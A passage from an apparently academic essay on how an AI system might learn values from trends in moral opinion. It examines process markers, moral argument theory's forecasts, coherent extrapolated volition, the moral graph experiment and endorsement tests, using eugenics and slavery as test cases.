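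*Buck v. Bell* shows how easily such a measure can fail. Carrie Buck had a lawyer, a trial and an appeal that reached the Supreme Court. A learner that checked only for these things would have rated Virginia's law favourably, because her lawyer's collusion was discovered much later.

Coercion is harder to define than it first appears. Indiana's 1907 law let an institution's doctor, its managers and two outside surgeons decide whether to sterilise each inmate. The law was plainly coercive in what it did, but not in how it was passed. Nobody forced California's legislators to vote for their sterilisation law either. A learner that marked down every reform that used force would also mark down abolition, which the British navy enforced at sea and the Union army enforced in the American South. If the learner checked only whether legislators voted freely, sterilisation would pass. The marker works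 as intended only if it tests whether the people who bore the burden were free to refuse or resist the change, which again depends on whose agreement matters.

Factual error would have been the hardest marker to measure, even though evidence against eugenics existed. Many eugenicists attributed "feeble-mindedness" to a recessive gene, which causes a condition only in people who inherit it from both parents. Suppose 1 person in 100 has the condition. If people choose partners without regard to it, 1 in 10 copies of the gene is the harmful version, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Nine tenths of the harmful copies are then in healthy carriers, whom no sterilisation law would cover.

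Let q be the share of copies of the gene that are harmful. If the state sterilises every affected person before they have children, the share after n generations is q/(1 + nq). Over ten generations, or roughly 250 years, q would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and the condition's frequency from 1 person in 100 to 1 in 400. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. The eugenicists were wrong about the gene, but even if they had been right, their programme would have worked very slowly.

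A learner could have read Punnett's paper, but it would also have read many more works by judges, doctors and professors who called eugenics settled science. Laughlin's book has a section on "bad biology" in the sterilisation statutes, so he too appeared to be correcting errors. A learner that judged accuracy by whether respected sources agreed would probably have concluded that eugenicists were correcting ignorance. To avoid that mistake, it would have needed to check the biology itself.

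A present-day model may be much better at checking such claims, but it would have the same difficulty with any error that current experts share.

### Whether the markers are moral premises

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) recommends using process markers to tell whether a change is progress without assuming the answer. She says that when a change comes about through learning or discovery, we have reason to believe that the outcome is progress.

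Critics can reply that the markers rest on moral assumptions. An enslaved person's escape, like a memoir of slavery, counts against slavery only if we already think that the person's refusal matters. An aristocrat who believed that social order depends on obedience would treat mass petitions as a symptom of decline. A review of Buchanan and Powell's book in The New York Review of Books complains that theories of this kind always defend the values of their authors' own time and place. Buchanan and Powell say that they assume "a broadly liberal moral perspective" when they list examples of people rightly ceasing to condemn something.

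Process markers, such as hearings and accurate beliefs, add information that a value trajectory lacks, so they can distinguish two countries whose survey figures follow the same path. But they can distinguish progress from regress only if we assume that they tend to lead to better values, and that assumption is an evaluative standard.

Defenders of the markers can accept this and reply that the standard is modest. More people agree that a policy should not rest on falsehoods, or that nobody should be the judge in their own case, than agree on any particular reform. Even people who defend cruel practices often accept these rules. Slaveholders who claimed that enslaved people were content conceded that their contentment mattered. Buchanan and Powell make a similar point about propaganda that compares people to rats or cockroaches. If most people did not already think that human beings deserve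 moral consideration, propagandists would not need to persuade them that their victims were less than human.

This reply is strong because the markers can count against the views of the person who applies them. If a eugenicist in 1918 had built a system to extend the trends of the day and told it to approve whatever its designer approved of, it would have approved of sterilisation. The system might have objected to sterilisation if it had instead been told to distrust any change imposed on people without a proper hearing. Many eugenicists could have accepted that second instruction without seeing that it could count against their own cause.

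But the reply works only against people who share its premises. The secessionists cared more about white Southerners' superior rank than about whether enslaved people were content. A learner would also have to decide how much weight to give each marker, since a reform can do well on one and badly on another, and it couldn't get those weights by counting petitions or referendums.

Buchanan and Powell reject the idea that an elite should use their account to guide humanity towards moral progress, and they point to the harm done by people who claimed moral expertise. A company that scored social movements on process markers and adjusted its AI system's values accordingly would come close to acting as such an elite. It could reduce the danger by publishing the scores and letting others challenge them.

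### Animals and future people

The demand for a hearing is hardest to apply to those who cannot speak. In a reply to Buchanan and Powell, Sauer (2019) notes that they place great weight on changes that widen the circle of moral concern. Animals are among the most likely candidates for the next such change, but they cannot petition a legislature or explain what is wrong with their cages.

Anderson offers a partial answer by counting actions as well as words as resistance. Researchers can test whether a hen will push through a heavy door to reach more space, and an animal's repeated attempts to escape are evidence that something is wrong. But this evidence concerns only the animal's own situation. An enslaved person who escaped could also describe the system, say what should replace it and answer a slaveholder's arguments. A learner that counted only protests and testimony would give a low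 score to any reform on behalf of animals, however good it was.

Future people can't even try to escape, so someone alive today has to represent them. The obvious remedy is to give credit to a reform when its supporters speak for people who cannot speak for themselves. Most British abolitionists did this for enslaved people across the Atlantic, and most of us are glad they did.

Eugenicists made the same claim. Olson wrote that locking up "defective" people protected the present generation, while sterilising them protected future ones. He and his allies would have told any learner that future generations were the people most affected, that their interests had been ignored until then, and that the eugenics movement was finally representing them. To reject that claim, the learner would have needed to know that the biology was wrong, or that Carrie Buck's right to have children outweighed the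 benefits eugenicists promised to future generations.

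## Weighting trends by the arguments behind them

A learner would have had to examine the eugenicists' reasons to reject their claim to speak for future generations. Moral argument theory is the most developed attempt to predict changes in values from the reasons people give for them. Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and colleagues developed it at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. They think an opinion gains support over time if people can defend it with kinds of argument that nearly everyone accepts.

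A designer could use the theory to weight trends, extending those that such arguments support and distrusting the others. This would distinguish the two trends in the mirror example, since arguments from fairness and liberty support the religious minority's right to hold office in both countries. A learner that followed these arguments would extend the rise in country A and reject the fall in country B.

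### How researchers measure argument advantage

The theory takes its list of arguments from moral foundations theory, a branch of moral psychology. Arguments that appeal to harm, fairness or liberty concern what happens to individuals, while those that appeal to authority, loyalty or purity concern the group and its rules. In American surveys, both liberals and conservatives call harm and fairness relevant to their moral judgements, but mainly conservatives say the same of authority, loyalty and purity.

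An opinion has an argument advantage if harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) measures this by first asking people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Participants then see a list of general arguments, including "someone acts unfairly" and "someone is denied his or her rights". They tick the ones that justify their own opinion and, separately, the ones they expect their opponents to use.

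Suppose 40 per cent of participants select rights as an argument for same-sex marriage and 10 per cent select it as an argument against. The difference is 0.30. If the difference is 0.10 for harm and 0.20 for liberty, the average of the three is 0.20, which is the argument advantage of supporting same-sex marriage. The score can range from −1 to 1, and the opposite opinion has the same score with the sign reversed.

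People largely agree about which arguments each side of a moral issue can use. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, found similar judgments across groups in the United States and Britain. Even people who reject an opinion give it roughly the same score as people who hold it, since an opponent of same-sex marriage, for example, can see that its supporters appeal to fairness. But the participants were asked only which arguments people could use, not whether those arguments are true.

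### The two-group model

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to explain why an argument advantage should make an opinion spread, even though conservatives respond to arguments on both sides. The model divides a population into liberals, who respond only to harm, fairness and liberty arguments, and conservatives, who respond equally to every kind of argument.

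At each step, everyone has a small chance d of hearing an argument for another person's opinion. A listener who disagrees switches sides with probability s, but a liberal who already holds the opinion with the argument advantage switches with probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage.

Suppose a town has 10,000 liberals and 10,000 conservatives, and half of each group supports a reform with an argument advantage of 0.5. Let d be 0.1 and s be 0.2. Of the 5,000 liberals who oppose the reform, 500 hear an argument, 250 of them from a supporter, and 50 of those 250 change their minds. Of the 5,000 liberals who support it, 250 hear an argument against it and 25 change their minds. Among conservatives, 50 people switch in each direction. After one step, liberal support has risen from 5,000 to 5,025, and conservative support is still 5,000.

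In the next step, conservatives hear slightly more arguments for the reform than against it, so their support starts to rise too. If q is the liberal share of the population, and l and c are the shares of liberals and conservatives who support the reform, conservative support changes by dsq(l − c). In the second step this adds only a quarter of a person on average, but the increase gets larger as the liberals move ahead. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024), in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, use this delay to explain why the gap between the two groups can widen while both are moving in the same direction.

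When the two groups are combined, the share p of the whole population that supports the reform rises by dsqa × l(1 − p) at each step. This increase represents the liberal supporters who would have switched away if the opposing arguments had moved them, 25 people out of 20,000 in the first step. None of these quantities can be negative, so support for an opinion with an argument advantage never falls in the model, and any backlash must come from something the model leaves out.

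Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, list some of the influences it leaves out, including social movements, critical moments in politics and changes in media coverage. They expect these to have temporary effects, while the arguments have a steady effect in one direction.

### Forecasts of American opinion

The researchers forecast the yearly change in an opinion's log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the share who agree to the share who disagree) as α + β × argument advantage. They fit α and β to the past trends of many opinions at once. With GSS data up to 2010, α was 0.01 and β was 0.23.

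An opinion with an argument advantage of 0.2 therefore gains 0.056 a year, or 0.448 over eight years. This multiplies the odds by about 1.57, so support of 40 per cent in 2010 would rise to 51 per cent in 2018. With an argument advantage of −0.2, support would fall from 40 to 33 per cent over the same period.

Strimling and colleagues tested this method on 63 opinions and compared it with extending each opinion's past trend and with predicting no change. The table gives the mean squared error, the average of the squared prediction errors in percentage points.

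| Forecast | Argument advantage | Past trends | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 from 2010 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| 2018 from 2012 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| 2018 from 2014 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 2018 from 2016 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| 2021, registered in advance | 29.7 | 29.7 | 32.7 |

For the eight-year forecast, the square roots of these errors are about 4.5 points with argument advantage, 5.3 with past trends and 6.7 with no change. Argument advantage clearly improves the forecast, but someone forecasting in 2010 could not have used it, because the researchers measured it years later. If people come to associate fairness with whichever side is winning, the measure may partly reflect the outcome it is used to predict. Nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

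The registered forecast avoids this problem because the researchers published it before the results came out. It covered 60 of their 102 opinions and was meant for the 2020 survey, which the pandemic delayed until the winter and spring of 2021. Argument advantage met the researchers' criterion for success by beating the forecast of no change, but its typical error was only about 0.3 points lower, and it tied with past trends. It predicted the direction of change correctly for 68 per cent of the opinions, compared with 60 per cent for past trends.

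The largest errors concerned free speech for people who advocate military rule. Opinion on this shifted sharply in a survey that ran before and after the attack on the US Capitol. Excluding 14 opinions connected to that attack or to the protests over George Floyd's murder reduces the errors to 15.7 for argument advantage, 18.3 for past trends and 21.3 for no change. The researchers chose these exclusions after seeing the results, so this comparison is weaker evidence. In *The triumph of secular individualism*, a 2022 press release from the Institute for Futures Studies, Strimling said that the model "did considerably better than all known methods", but its tie with past trends does not support that claim.

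The researchers also published forecasts for every second year up to 2030. No one seems to have scored the 2022 and 2024 forecasts, and the Institute for Futures Studies still cites only the 2021 result in a policy brief on the model. Results on individual questions are mixed. In the GSS, support for legal abortion for any reason rose by about 10 points between 2018 and 2024, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts growing acceptance of same-sex relations, but acceptance was 2 points lower in 2024 than in 2018. Good Authority's *Young Republicans are becoming more conservative* reports that support for traditional gender roles rose between about 2021 and 2024, mostly among Republicans, although the theory predicts a decline.

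Gallup's 2026 survey shows a similar pattern. According to The Washington Times (2026), Gallup's senior editor wrote that the trend towards permissive attitudes "has largely plateaued or pulled back in recent years". The share of Americans who call abortion morally acceptable fell from 54 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026.

A few such years do not refute the theory, because it predicts that arguments will prevail only over long periods. Without a deadline, that defence could excuse almost any failure, but the forecasts for 2030 provide one.

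### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

The 2025 study extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies, using two international survey programmes that began in the 1980s. The researchers measured argument advantage with 965 people from the United States and Greece, whose answers agreed almost perfectly. They then checked whether opinions with a larger advantage had gained support faster.

In the preregistered analysis, the correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.87 for ten issues in 50 societies, 0.54 for fifteen issues in 14 societies, and 0.63 with all the data. Change had a correlation of −0.65 with the corresponding score for authority, loyalty and purity arguments, so opinions that relied on those arguments tended to lose support. The analysis included every opinion together with its opposite, so question wording could not determine the result.

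A correlation of 0.63 allows large exceptions, and this selection from the results includes some of them. Change is measured in log odds per decade, so a value of 0.64 means that the odds almost doubled in a decade.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +0.64 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +0.36 |
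| Keeping money that one has found can be justified | 0.00 | +0.34 |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | +0.14 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −0.38 |

Strimling and colleagues say the theory's prediction was clearly wrong for immigrants' rights. They suggest that rising migration made people worry about its economic and social consequences, which their list of moral arguments does not cover. The figure for beating children also goes against the theory and the 2022 press release, which said that acceptance of corporal punishment would soon be marginal around the world.

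These rows are failures for a forecaster, but they may be the most useful ones in the table for a designer who wants to judge trends. Extrapolation would project that acceptance of beating children will keep growing, while a learner that weighted trends by their arguments would reject that trend, as most readers probably would.

### An experiment on persuasion

Correlations can't show that arguments caused the changes. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested the effect of arguments in an experiment on 375 Americans. The participants rated their agreement with nine opinions on a scale from −100 to 100, then rated them again a week later. Before the second rating, some read a short argument from harm or fairness for each opinion, some read an argument from authority, loyalty or purity, and the rest read nothing. The table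 gives the average change in agreement.

| Participants | No argument | Authority, loyalty or purity | Harm or fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |

Harm and fairness arguments moved both liberals and conservatives by about 9 points compared with no argument, and the other arguments moved only conservatives. This matches what the two-group model assumes. Strimling says the debate has a "built-in moral tilt" (Institute for Futures Studies, *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*). The effects are small on a 200-point scale, and the experiment did not test whether they lasted.

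Some of the nine opinions were conservative. One was support for banning pornography, on the harm argument that the business exploits women. Another was support for keeping up military spending, on the ground that the armed forces protect human rights. Results for single opinions were too noisy to interpret, but these arguments show that writers can defend conservative policies in terms of harm and fairness too. In its policy brief, the institute advises marketers and campaigners to test which moral principles their messages appeal to. If they follow this advice, public debate will contain more harm and fairness arguments, whether or not the causes deserve support.

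### What the signal measures

Argument advantage identifies opinions that people can defend persuasively. It indicates moral progress only if harm, fairness and liberty are the right reasons for holding a moral opinion, and neither the forecasts nor the model can establish that they are.

The forecasts can't separate moral progress from drift or regress, because their direction depends on past trends. If every opinion in the GSS had moved the other way, the same fitting procedure would have given a β of −0.23, and the researchers would have forecast a decline for opinions supported by arguments from harm, fairness and liberty. The theory would then have failed, but the forecasts might have been just as accurate.

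In the model, opinions spread because some people are unmoved by certain kinds of argument. Suppose that half of a society responded only to arguments from authority, loyalty and purity, while everyone else responded to all kinds of argument. Under the same equations, the whole society would then move towards the opinions best supported by those three kinds of argument. Jansson and Strimling describe the general result as the spread of ideas held by "the most restrictive individuals", but being hard to persuade does not make those individuals right.

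Eriksson and colleagues found that Americans with higher verbal ability are more likely to hold opinions with an argument advantage. Across 35 policies, the correlation between argument advantage and the effect of ability was 0.85. But the effect was largest among extreme liberals and smaller among conservatives. Their explanation is that ability helps people see which opinions fit the values they already have. If they are right, the opinions of people with higher verbal ability don't show which values are correct.

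The assumption that these are the right reasons largely fits how people in many societies reason about morality. Strimling and colleagues had questionnaire data on moral reasons for 48 of their 94 societies, and people in all 48 relied more on harm and fairness than on authority, loyalty and purity. (The questionnaires did not cover liberty.) A designer who relied on harm and fairness would therefore not be imposing the outlook of American liberals on everyone else. People who disagree about divorce or abortion could still accept the same reasons as relevant, which would make those reasons a better standard than one that only the designer accepts.

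This is a good argument for giving harm and fairness considerable weight, but it doesn't justify giving the other reasons no weight, which is what argument advantage does. The conservatives in Jansson and Strimling's experiment rated harm and fairness at 3.2 out of 5 and the other reasons at 2.9. They could reasonably object if a designer ignored loyalty altogether because of such a small gap.

The argument also treats the popularity of a reason as evidence that it is good. Popper's objection to adopting the morality of the future applies here too, since a kind of reason can become popular for causes unrelated to its merits. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that rising prosperity after industrialisation may have started the shift in moral values that set off the process. If so, the reliance on harm and fairness is itself part of a value trajectory, and someone who thinks wealth has made people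 selfish would call that trajectory a decline.

A shared concern about harm can also hide disagreement about who is being harmed. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026) reports twelve studies in which liberals and conservatives differed over who is especially vulnerable. Two people may both tick "harm" on a survey about abortion, one thinking of the woman and the other of the fetus.

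### Slavery as a test case

Some opponents of abolition argued as the theory predicts. According to Santa Clara University's *Dobbs, abolition and women's right to bodily integrity*, Jesuits writing in the Roman journal *Civiltà Cattolica* attributed the campaign against slavery to a "mania for liberty and disrespect for authority". Argument advantage would have favoured abolition, since liberty was on its side and authority was on the other.

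American slaveholders were harder to answer because many of them argued from harm. In the early decades of the republic, defenders of slavery often called it a necessary evil, but by the 1830s more of them were calling it a positive good. They claimed that masters looked after enslaved people in sickness and old age, and warned that emancipation would lead to massacres. They also appealed to fairness for themselves as owners who would lose their property, and to their liberty as citizens of self-governing states.

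Suppose a pollster had measured argument advantage among white Southern voters in 1850, with one argument of each kind.

| Argument | Ticked for abolition (%) | Ticked against abolition (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 30 | 60 | −0.30 |
| Fairness | 35 | 40 | −0.05 |
| Liberty | 50 | 40 | +0.10 |

The average is about −0.08, so a learner would have treated abolition as an opinion to distrust. These figures are invented, and nobody can know the real ones. The evidence that different groups give similar scores comes from present-day surveys. Enslaved people would surely have answered differently, but a survey in the South would have left them out. Present-day participants would give abolition a very large advantage, partly because they know how historians have judged it.

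The slaveholders' harm arguments were false or misleading. Britain had freed about 800,000 people in its colonies in the 1830s, and the predicted massacres did not follow. But a participant who ticks "harm" adds the same amount to the score whether the claim is true or false. The eugenicists' promise to spare future generations from suffering would have raised their score too.

### Reasons that cause and reasons that justify

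A reason causes a change of opinion if people would not have changed their minds without it. A reason justifies the change if it is true and supports the new opinion. Fear of massacres caused some white Southerners to oppose emancipation, but it did not justify their opposition. Fairness may justify treating immigrants equally, but it has not caused the public to accept equal treatment. A reason can do both, as when a parent stops hitting a child after learning that hitting does lasting damage.

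Moral argument theory is about causes, so a learner would need to compare people who heard an argument with otherwise similar people who did not to find out which reasons cause changes. Jansson and Strimling's experiment provides such a comparison on a small scale. For historical changes, a learner might compare towns that an argument reached early with towns that it reached late.

Weighting trends by the arguments behind them could not simply rely on asking people for their reasons, because people may change their stated reasons to fit their position. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes seven studies by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues on attitudes to sex work and abortion. Supporters and opponents of decriminalising sex work both said that harm was important to their view. But their general concern about harm did not predict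 which side they took, whereas concern about fairness predicted support and concern about purity predicted opposition. When opponents read that decriminalisation would reduce harm, they rated harm as less important to their position and emphasised other reasons.

That last result suggests testing whether people keep an opinion after learning that their stated reason for it is false. If they do, the reason probably wasn't what led them to hold it, and a learner could give less weight to trends among people who respond this way. The test would not show that their opinion is wrong, however, since they may have a better reason they did not mention.

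To judge whether a reason justifies a change, the learner would first need to check the factual claims behind it. A language model with access to reports from the British colonies could have found that the slaveholders' prediction had failed. The learner would then need to check whether the reason supports the conclusion. Even if masters had cared well for old and sick workers, this would not have justified owning them, and few slaveholders would have accepted slavery for themselves in return for such care. A learner can look for such inconsistencies by applying an argument to other cases, but somebody must decide which cases are alike in the ways that matter.

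Finally, the learner would need to know how much each reason counts. Argument advantage weights every item on the list equally, so a reason's weight depends on how researchers draw up the list. Most of the 2025 study averaged harm, fairness and liberty, but the preregistered analysis added violence as a separate item. Since violence is a form of harm, harm's share of the total rose from a third to a half. A forecaster can choose between the two versions by checking which predicts surveys better, but that check can't tell a designer whether preventing harm matters more than protecting liberty, because surveys measure only which opinion gained support.

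## Asking whether people would endorse the change on reflection

A designer could seek the reflective endorsement of the people whose values are changing, rather than deciding alone how much each reason counts. People reflectively endorse a change if they approve of it after considering it with good information and without pressure. This test could distinguish between the two countries whose survey figures mirror each other. Suppose voters in country B oppose the minority's right to hold office because they believe a false rumour, and would change their minds if they learned the truth. The fall in support in country B would then fail the test, while the rise in country A might pass.

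### Coherent extrapolated volition

Fred asks a friend for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The friend knows the diamond is in box B, so handing over box A would not help Fred. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this case to distinguish a person's decision (box A) from the person's volition (the box with the diamond). He proposed that the first very powerful AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

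The condition that people were more like the people they wish they were covers cases such as a man who decides to kill someone he hates. He says he is protecting others, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he would be horrified by his decision once his hatred faded, the AI should leave that decision out of his volition. The condition that people had grown up together means that the AI also predicts how they would influence each other.

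"Extrapolation" here means estimating what a person would think after receiving new knowledge, thinking for a year or growing up for another fifty years. A reader asked Yudkowsky whether the AI would treat current and historical humans as a data set and extend the trends. He answered that the AI would use a detailed model of each person's mind. A trend in opinion would matter only as evidence about those minds.

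Yudkowsky expected the predictions to be uncertain, and called this uncertainty "spread". He called contradictions in what a person wants "muddle", and the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as they are now "distance". Under his first version of the rules, a strong and clear wish among 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and confused one among 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

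In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted the AI to discover which normal practices of today will horrify our descendants, and suggested keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school as candidates. To argue against programming in the answers directly, he imagines advising al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. We would tell them to build an AI that works out what they and everyone else would want if they knew more, rather than one that follows their present morality. He concludes that we should take the same advice, since we may be badly wrong too. Tarleton (2010), in a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, likewise presents the proposal as an alternative to programming one moral theory into a machine.

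Yudkowsky conceded that the result might be bad. If most people turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they could vote to disenfranchise the rest. He still would not write a list of rights into the starting version, because he would expect to get at least three out of ten wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI but not steer it. The judge would need a standard for evaluating the outcome, and would bring present-day moral errors to the decision.

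### The moral graph

If an AI system predicted what humanity would want after fifty more years of reflection, nobody could check the prediction. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticise Yudkowsky's proposal for treating people as black boxes. They ask people directly instead.

They recruited 500 Americans who matched the country's population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests that a user might send to ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participant about what they would pay attention to when answering. It tried to get past slogans by asking about choices the person had made in their own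 life, and summarised the result on a "values card".

GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers define "wiser" to mean that the new value makes the old one unnecessary in that situation, because it clarifies what was important about the old value or balances it with other important values. In one story, a parent moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity after realising that the point of discipline was a sense of achievement. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.

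The finished moral graph has 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages. It gives a value more credit when the values pointing to it have themselves beaten others, so a value can win without the most direct votes. On the abortion question, the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, it rose under PageRank but fell slightly in direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method finds expertise, although it is only one value on one question.

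Most participants (89.1 per cent) felt that the process represented them well, and 75.2 per cent gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also showed people their own value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent said their value's position was fair. An appendix cites this result as showing that 89 per cent endorsed the wiser value over their own. That is a stronger claim, because people can accept their value's position as fair and still think their own value is wiser.

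A published transcript gives another reason for caution. One participant, who had begun by calling abortion murder, rejected a card called "Religious Adherence" because it would have ChatGPT encourage Muslims and Buddhists in what the participant considered false religions. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and the participant then accepted it for fellow Christians only. But Klingefjord and colleagues propose the moral graph as a target for models that everyone uses.

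The stories are the weakest part of the design. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they say they do not know how easily a convincing story could sway people. A stronger test would show half the participants a story about moving from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally persuasive story about the reverse. A later section examines how AI systems change the opinions they are supposed to learn from.

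### Improvement as the correction of an error or omission

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues build on the moral graph and describe more generally how one value can improve on another. A new value may address an error or omission in the old one. When two values conflict, as honesty and tact sometimes do, a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the people one is talking to, may explain when each should come first. The researchers hope such accounts will let an AI system distinguish a change people would endorse on reflection from one that outside pressure or manipulation produced.

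On this account, rejecting slavery was an improvement because earlier norms had left out the interests of enslaved people. A return to slavery would leave those interests out again.

It is hard to say what counts as an omission. A supporter of exclusion in country B could complain that equal access to public office leaves out the country's religious character. Eugenicists complained that older morality had left out future generations. Edelman and colleagues themselves make a similar point against economists who try to adjust people's preferences to account for missing information, because the preferences don't determine what "full information" includes.

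On this view, the valuer, or the moral community, judges whether a value is an improvement, so no outsider has to supply a list of correct values. But the valuer may judge the same value differently before and after the change.

### Forward and backward endorsement

A change has forward endorsement if people with the earlier values would accept it after hearing a fair description of it. It has backward endorsement if people with the later values approve of it when they look back.

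| | Later people approve | Later people disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier people would accept the change | The end of duelling, if most duellists privately thought the custom absurd | National Prohibition, popular in 1919 and repealed in 1933 |
| Earlier people would reject the change | Acceptance of interracial marriage; successful indoctrination | A conqueror's religion that never wins converts |

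Acceptance of interracial marriage and successful indoctrination get the same result on this test. Suppose a government takes over the schools and teaches for forty years that a minority is dangerous. If 95 per cent of the next generation then support excluding the minority and are grateful for their education, the change has backward endorsement, because people approve of it after it has happened. More thorough indoctrination would increase that approval.

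Forward endorsement would catch this case if the parents of those children would have been appalled by the result. But it would also have rejected reforms. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He expects something in any good future would horrify us too.

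Combining the tests doesn't help a designer distinguish the indoctrination from the acceptance of interracial marriage. Both changes fail if the designer requires both kinds of endorsement, and both pass if either kind is enough.

Defenders of this test can reasonably reply that indoctrinated people have not reflected freely, so their approval should not count. But most people who accept interracial marriage also learned their view partly from parents and teachers. To distinguish their education from indoctrination, a designer would have to look at process markers, such as whether the minority could respond, or check whether the lessons were true.

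A more promising reply is to divide the change into small steps. Few Americans of 1800 would have accepted the values of 2000, but each generation might have accepted the next step. The moral graph consists of such steps. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could add new values to it while people check one step at a time. However, a patient propagandist can also work in small steps, and a series of steps that people endorse may not lead to moral progress.

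### Endorsing every step of a cycle

Suppose a group of patients is choosing a value to guide an AI system that gives people their medical results. They start with candour (A). Someone points out that candour leaves out how frightened a patient may be, so they move to kindness (B). Someone else says that a kind system may hide things, which leaves out the patient's right to decide how much to hear, so they move to respect for the patient's choice (C). Then a doctor points out that respect for choice leaves out the facts patients need to choose well. Candour supplies those facts, so they return to A.

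Each step addressed a real omission. A learner that counted endorsed steps would record three improvements, although the group ended up where it began. The patients could look for a more comprehensive value that determines when each of the three should come first, but they might not find one they all accept.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if no individual's preferences do. Suppose the patients fall into three equal groups with these rankings.

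| Group | Least wise | Middle | Wisest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Candour (A) | Kindness (B) | Choice (C) |
| Second | Kindness (B) | Choice (C) | Candour (A) |
| Third | Choice (C) | Candour (A) | Kindness (B) |

The first and third groups think B is wiser than A, the first and second think C is wiser than B, and the second and third think A is wiser than C, so each step from A to B, B to C and C back to A wins two thirds of the votes. PageRank does not produce a winner either, because it gives each of the three values the same score, one third. A designer who stopped after one step would choose kindness, and one who stopped after two would choose respect for the patient's choice.

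Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in their data, and they ignored its arrows when they calculated the results. They expect cycles on questions where one side's gain is the other's loss, and say their method has no way to resolve them. They suggest giving the two sides separate models, or settling the question another way, such as by a vote.

Finding only one cycle is weak reassurance, because the graph offered few chances for cycles to form. Its 100 arrows cover less than 3 per cent of the 85 × 84 / 2 = 3,570 possible pairs among 85 values. If the arrows had joined random pairs in random directions, we would expect only about two closed triangles. A quarter of random triangles are cycles, so we would expect about 0.5 three-step cycles. GPT-4 matched related values instead of random ones, which probably created more chances for a cycle and makes the low number somewhat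 more informative. A convincing test would cover every pair within a small set of values.

### Objections to idealised judges

Participants in the moral graph experiment were ordinary people who typically spent fifteen minutes on the task. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on much better-informed judges, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the idea of such judges makes sense.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considers a judge who must compare all the lives a person could lead, and who needs to know what each is like from the inside to compare them fairly. But part of what it is like to live in an isolated religious community may be never having known anything else, and a judge who has already experienced many other lives cannot know what that is like. If the judge forgets each life before starting the next, it is unclear how anyone could recover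 all the memories at the end and weigh them together. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that someone who could take in so much would be very different from the original person, and she questions why their wishes should settle what is good for the original person.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with patterns of light that perform computations he cannot understand, and it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or has become an alien.

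Yudkowsky's idea of distance offers a partial reply. He imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot comprehend. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. An AI that followed this provisional rule would take warnings from distant selves seriously and ignore most of their positive plans. Many moral disputes also need much less than full information to resolve. The voters in country B, for example, would only have to learn that the rumour was false.

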